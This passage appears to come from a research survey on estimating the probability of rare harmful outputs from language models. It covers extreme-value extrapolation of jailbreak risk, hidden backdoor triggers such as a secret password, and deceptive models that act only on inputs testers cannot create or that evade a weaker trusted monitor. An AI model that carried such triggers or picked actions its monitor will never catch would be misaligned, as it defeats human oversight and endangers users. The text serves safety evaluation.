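The multiplier q^(α−2) can lower the estimate when the true probability is uncertain. Suppose the true probability is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in a billion. At α = 2 the multiplier is 1, and the estimate with the lowest expected loss is the average, about five in a million. At α = 1.5 with a negligible ε, the estimate with the lowest expected loss is one in ten million. Expected harm calculated from this second estimate would be 50 times too low.

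The benchmark is also noisy for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 2³² inputs, so its "true" value has a relative error of about 48 per cent. The methods' own errors are much larger. According to Parulekar and Liu, their spread from token to token ranges from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten.

### Extrapolating to untested requests

A developer can test only a small fraction of the requests that users will make. For each tested request, the developer can estimate the probability of a harmful output, then find the share F of requests whose probability is at most some threshold. The chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds the threshold is then 1 − Fⁿ. If one request in 1,000 exceeds it, the chance is 63 per cent for 1,000 new requests.

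Angell and colleagues tested this on their 7,725 rewordings and accurately predicted the rest from 30 per cent of them. However, a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups, which makes prediction easier than it would be for new topics. The method also cannot predict a probability higher than the highest in the tested group.

Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory to go beyond the highest tested value. Let p be the probability that a request leads to the harmful output, and give the request the score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel, for which the tail is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

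ln(share of requests with a score above ψ) = b − cψ

They fit b and c to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that about one request in n exceeds, ψ = (b + ln n)/c. Converting this score back into a probability gives

−ln p = e^(−b/c) · n^(−1/c)

The surprise of the harmful output, −ln p, therefore falls as a power of n. Suppose the surprise is 20 nats for the riskiest of 100 requests and 15 nats for the riskiest of 1,000. Each further tenfold increase in n multiplies it by 0.75, so it is 11.25 nats for 10,000 requests and 8.4 nats for 100,000. The highest probability of the harmful output thus rises from two in a billion among 100 requests to about one in 4,600 among 100,000.

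In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then computed the probability of one fixed harmful answer to each request. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error across all forecasts was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28 per cent must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average.

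The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

The probability of one fixed answer excludes other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per request and counted those that contained a keyword indicating that information. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half. They suggest importance sampling, a method Angell and colleagues later used, as a more efficient way to obtain the probabilities.

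Small risks can add up over many requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, with an average error of 1.3 powers of ten when they used 1,000 test requests.

The largest forecasts covered no more than about 1,000 times as many requests as the test, and the tested and future requests came from the same distribution. Extrapolation also assumes that the riskiest future requests resemble the riskiest tested ones. If one request in a million contains a trigger that works in a completely different way, a test of 1,000 requests has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing it, in which case the fitted line can't be used to predict it.

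### Hidden triggers

A model could contain a trigger that no feasible method can find. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a model acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a particular logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₃ or x₄", all of which must be true at once. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method can decide in every case whether such a formula has a solution, or even approximate the number of solutions. Importance sampling and splitting would both fail if they could not distinguish inputs close to a solution from other inputs. It is therefore unlikely that any efficient method can give accurate estimates for every possible network.

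The centre accepts that accurate estimates are infeasible in general, but argues that they are unnecessary. A random assignment of true and false satisfies a clause with three different variables seven times out of eight. If the clauses were independent, all C clauses would be true with probability (7/8)^C, or about 1.6 in a million for 100 clauses. This is the correct average over random formulas, although a particular formula may have no solution.

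An estimate for random networks would be very poor for a trained one, because training does not choose a network at random. The centre hopes to start with such an estimate and update it alongside training, using the same information that shaped the model. The updates might be feasible, since the training was. Any deliberate tendency to cause harm would have to arise during training, so the updated estimate could reflect it.

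This reply is a research plan, not yet a method. Researchers have made progress on its starting point. Parulekar and Liu report that Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of wide random networks without running them on sampled inputs, sometimes more accurately than sampling could, including for rare events. Nobody has shown how to carry such an estimate through a language model's training. The plan also offers little help to someone who receives only a finished model, because whoever planted a trigger could withhold the training data.

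The centre identifies problems with its first proposal, which passes an approximate distribution of activations from one layer of the network to the next. The approximation can omit where information came from. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and a later layer computes the same function and checks whether the answers agree. They always agree, but a method that treats the two answers as independent coin flips estimates the chance of agreement as one half.

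The choice of loss causes another problem. The centre considers fitting each layer's distribution by minimising a KL divergence, which is an average over typical activations. A feature related to lethality might be essential for estimating the chance of catastrophe but barely affect that average, so the fitted distribution could ignore it. The centre calls finding a more suitable loss a major open question.

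### The choice of inputs and the detector of harm

Even an exact estimate applies only to the stated distribution of inputs. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers only after a secret password of 128 random bits. On random inputs, the probability of harm is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, but anyone who has the password gets a harmful answer every time.

The Alignment Research Center suggests using broader distributions, for example by adding noise to the training inputs or by treating the red team's search process as a distribution. Researchers could then estimate how likely the red team is to find a harmful input, even if it has not yet found one. The centre concedes that this would not catch every deceptive model. A model might produce harmful output only when given an input that it predicts will appear in the future but that testers cannot create, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle.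 The centre hopes to base the estimate on everything the model can predict about future inputs, but it has no method for doing so yet.

Every method also needs a way to recognise harm. Wu and Hilton's event is a single token, which is trivial to recognise. For plans and actions, the centre imagines using a weaker but trusted AI system as the detector. It would have more time than the stronger model, and could question that model and run experiments. If the detector catches only a small share of harmful actions, the estimate is too low but can still separate deceptive models from harmless ones. But if the stronger model can identify actions that the detector will never catch, it can cause harm while its estimated risk stays at zero.

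False alarms limit how small a risk the estimate can reveal. Suppose the detector wrongly flags one harmless action in a million. A harmless model then has an estimated risk of 1 in a million, and a model that causes a catastrophe once in a billion actions has an estimated risk of 1.001 in a million. The centre hopes to improve detectors by examining why an action looks harmless, especially whether the model chose it in order to look harmless. It has given this work lower priority because it expects estimation to be the harder problem.
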